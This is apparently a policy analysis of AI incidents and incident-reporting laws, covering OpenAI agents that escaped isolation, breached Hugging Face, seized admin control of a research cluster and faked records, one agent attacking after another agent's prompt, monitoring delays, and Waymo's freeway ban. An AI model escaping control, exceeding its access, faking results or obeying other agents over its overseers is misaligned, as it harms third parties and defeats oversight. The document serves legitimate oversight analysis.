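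The case supports Cotra's view of what agents can do, since they escaped isolation, divided up the work and took control of servers. It gives less support to the "more than halfway" claim, because agents that want a good score have no obvious reason to stay hidden once the test is over. They also cooperated poorly, with some blocking each other's work and others refusing to take part after reading the message board. But one agent that had hesitated to attack Hugging Face went ahead after another posted a message telling it to, so individual agents' scruples are a weak defence.

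OpenAI limited the outside investigation to events up to 13 July, so it did not cover the agents gaining administrative control of OpenAI's research cluster on 19 July. This is the step that most resembles the start of Cotra's scenario, and the only detailed public account of it comes from OpenAI.

### Who could stop each system

| Case | Who could stop it | How quickly they did |
|---|---|---|
| Gym agent | Andrew | After the stranger had lost the place |
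| Claude tests | Anthropic and its testing partner | Nobody intervened during the runs, and Anthropic found the January case in August |
| UK test | AISI | Within an hour of the alert, three days after the behaviour began |
| OpenAI's agents | OpenAI, and Hugging Face on its own servers | 11 days after the second message board appeared, and at least seven weeks after staff first saw one in use |
| Waymo's taxis on freeways | Waymo and the California Department of Motor Vehicles | Waymo paused in May, and the department imposed a ban within days of new errors in November |

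Switching the systems off took little time in all of these cases. Most of the delay came earlier, when nobody had noticed the problem or those who had could not tell what it meant. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

OpenAI has also changed what happens after an alert. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule for the most serious alerts, under which the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it watches, so OpenAI will be constantly tempted to cut back on it.

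### OpenAI's pause

On 20 July OpenAI shut down the service that ran agents' code during training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. Other research and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

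A further restriction on 7 August covered only the Astra model, because early evidence suggested it might have critical hacking abilities. Most of the computing power this freed went to other models, which used 17.2% more over the next week. OpenAI's figures imply that Astra-class work had been about a quarter of total use, which fell by only about 2%.

Moving the chips to weaker models was a sensible result if the danger lay in Astra's unusual skill at hacking. But if the restriction was meant to give safety work time to catch up with research as a whole, a 2% drop achieved almost nothing. Weaker models can also do harm, since GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the agents' activity in the Hugging Face case.

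OpenAI decided for itself what to pause and when to resume, as it had with another internal model that works on long tasks. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that in July, after that model took unauthorised actions, the company halted its staff's access, added new tests, and then restored limited use.

### Waymo's freeway ban

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. In May 2026 it suspended freeway rides because its cars had driven into construction zones. It recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to the freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. In November, three of its taxis entered a closed construction area near Burlingame, and another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

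The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo from all the state's freeways on 11 November after its cars made errors in construction zones. The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", although Waymo says the errors caused no injuries or collisions. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too, but its taxis still run on city streets.

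Waymo says its cars are safer than human drivers. They cause few significant injuries, and their crash rate per mile is falling, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). This record is compatible with the California DMV's freeway ban, because an average over all miles can hide a serious fault in a rare situation.

A low overall crash rate can hide a high one in rare conditions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers have one injury crash per million miles and Waymo's cars have 0.2. One mile in 10,000 runs through a construction closure, where Waymo's crash rate is 100 times the human average. Closures would account for only 0.01 of the 0.2, so the overall record would look excellent even though road workers were in danger. The same problem arises when people trust AI agents because of their record on routine tasks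 and then give them an unusual one.

Like OpenAI's computing power, Waymo's taxis could move to other work. But this fault occurs in a particular place, so taking the cars off the freeway removes the danger to people working there. A bigger difference is that the decision belongs to the DMV, which is outside the company and did not have to wait for an injury before acting. Waymo has to prove that the cars are ready to return. The DMV's job is also easier because police and road crews can see a taxi in a closed lane, while only OpenAI had access to the records of what its agents were doing.

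### What the reporting laws would catch

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. The law counts four kinds of event:

- Somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and death or injury results.
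- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk by the possibility of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out such deception do not count.

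New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can cost them up to $1 million.

Under California's definitions, the gym case and the four Claude incidents would probably not be reportable, because nobody was hurt and there is no sign that the models tried to deceive Anthropic. OpenAI's case is arguable. Its agents faked records during a test of hacking rather than deception, which favours treating the case as reportable. But a lawyer could dispute whether the agents were deceiving OpenAI or only a scoring program, and whether their behaviour showed a higher risk of catastrophe.

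The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, has a similar gap. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to shut down its most powerful models, much like the DMV's power over Waymo. It would also require reports of certain serious events, including loss of control, but not if they happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. That exemption could cover every agent incident described here except the one at the gym.

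Deadlines also do little to speed up discovery. A 72-hour limit would not have revealed the January Claude case before August. At OpenAI, one team had seen the warning signs in May, but the people handling the July outage did not know what those signs meant.

Gradual delegation could go wrong without producing any incident of this kind. If the online shop stops reading its agents' changes and a few customers in every hundred pay too much, nobody dies and no model escapes control. Neither law would cover the shop anyway, because it is not an AI developer. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, which comes closer to covering gradual delegation. But those summaries only concern catastrophic risk, and a company's staff can lose control of its research long before anyone would call the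 result a catastrophe.

The DMV's approach would catch more, because the DMV acts on errors that have not yet hurt anyone. A similar duty for agents would cover any serious breach of their permissions, and would apply to firms that use agents as well as those that build them. It would still miss a firm whose agents stay within their permissions only because the firm keeps widening them. To detect that, a regulator would have to ask how many decisions now take effect without a person's approval, which neither California nor New York requires companies to report.
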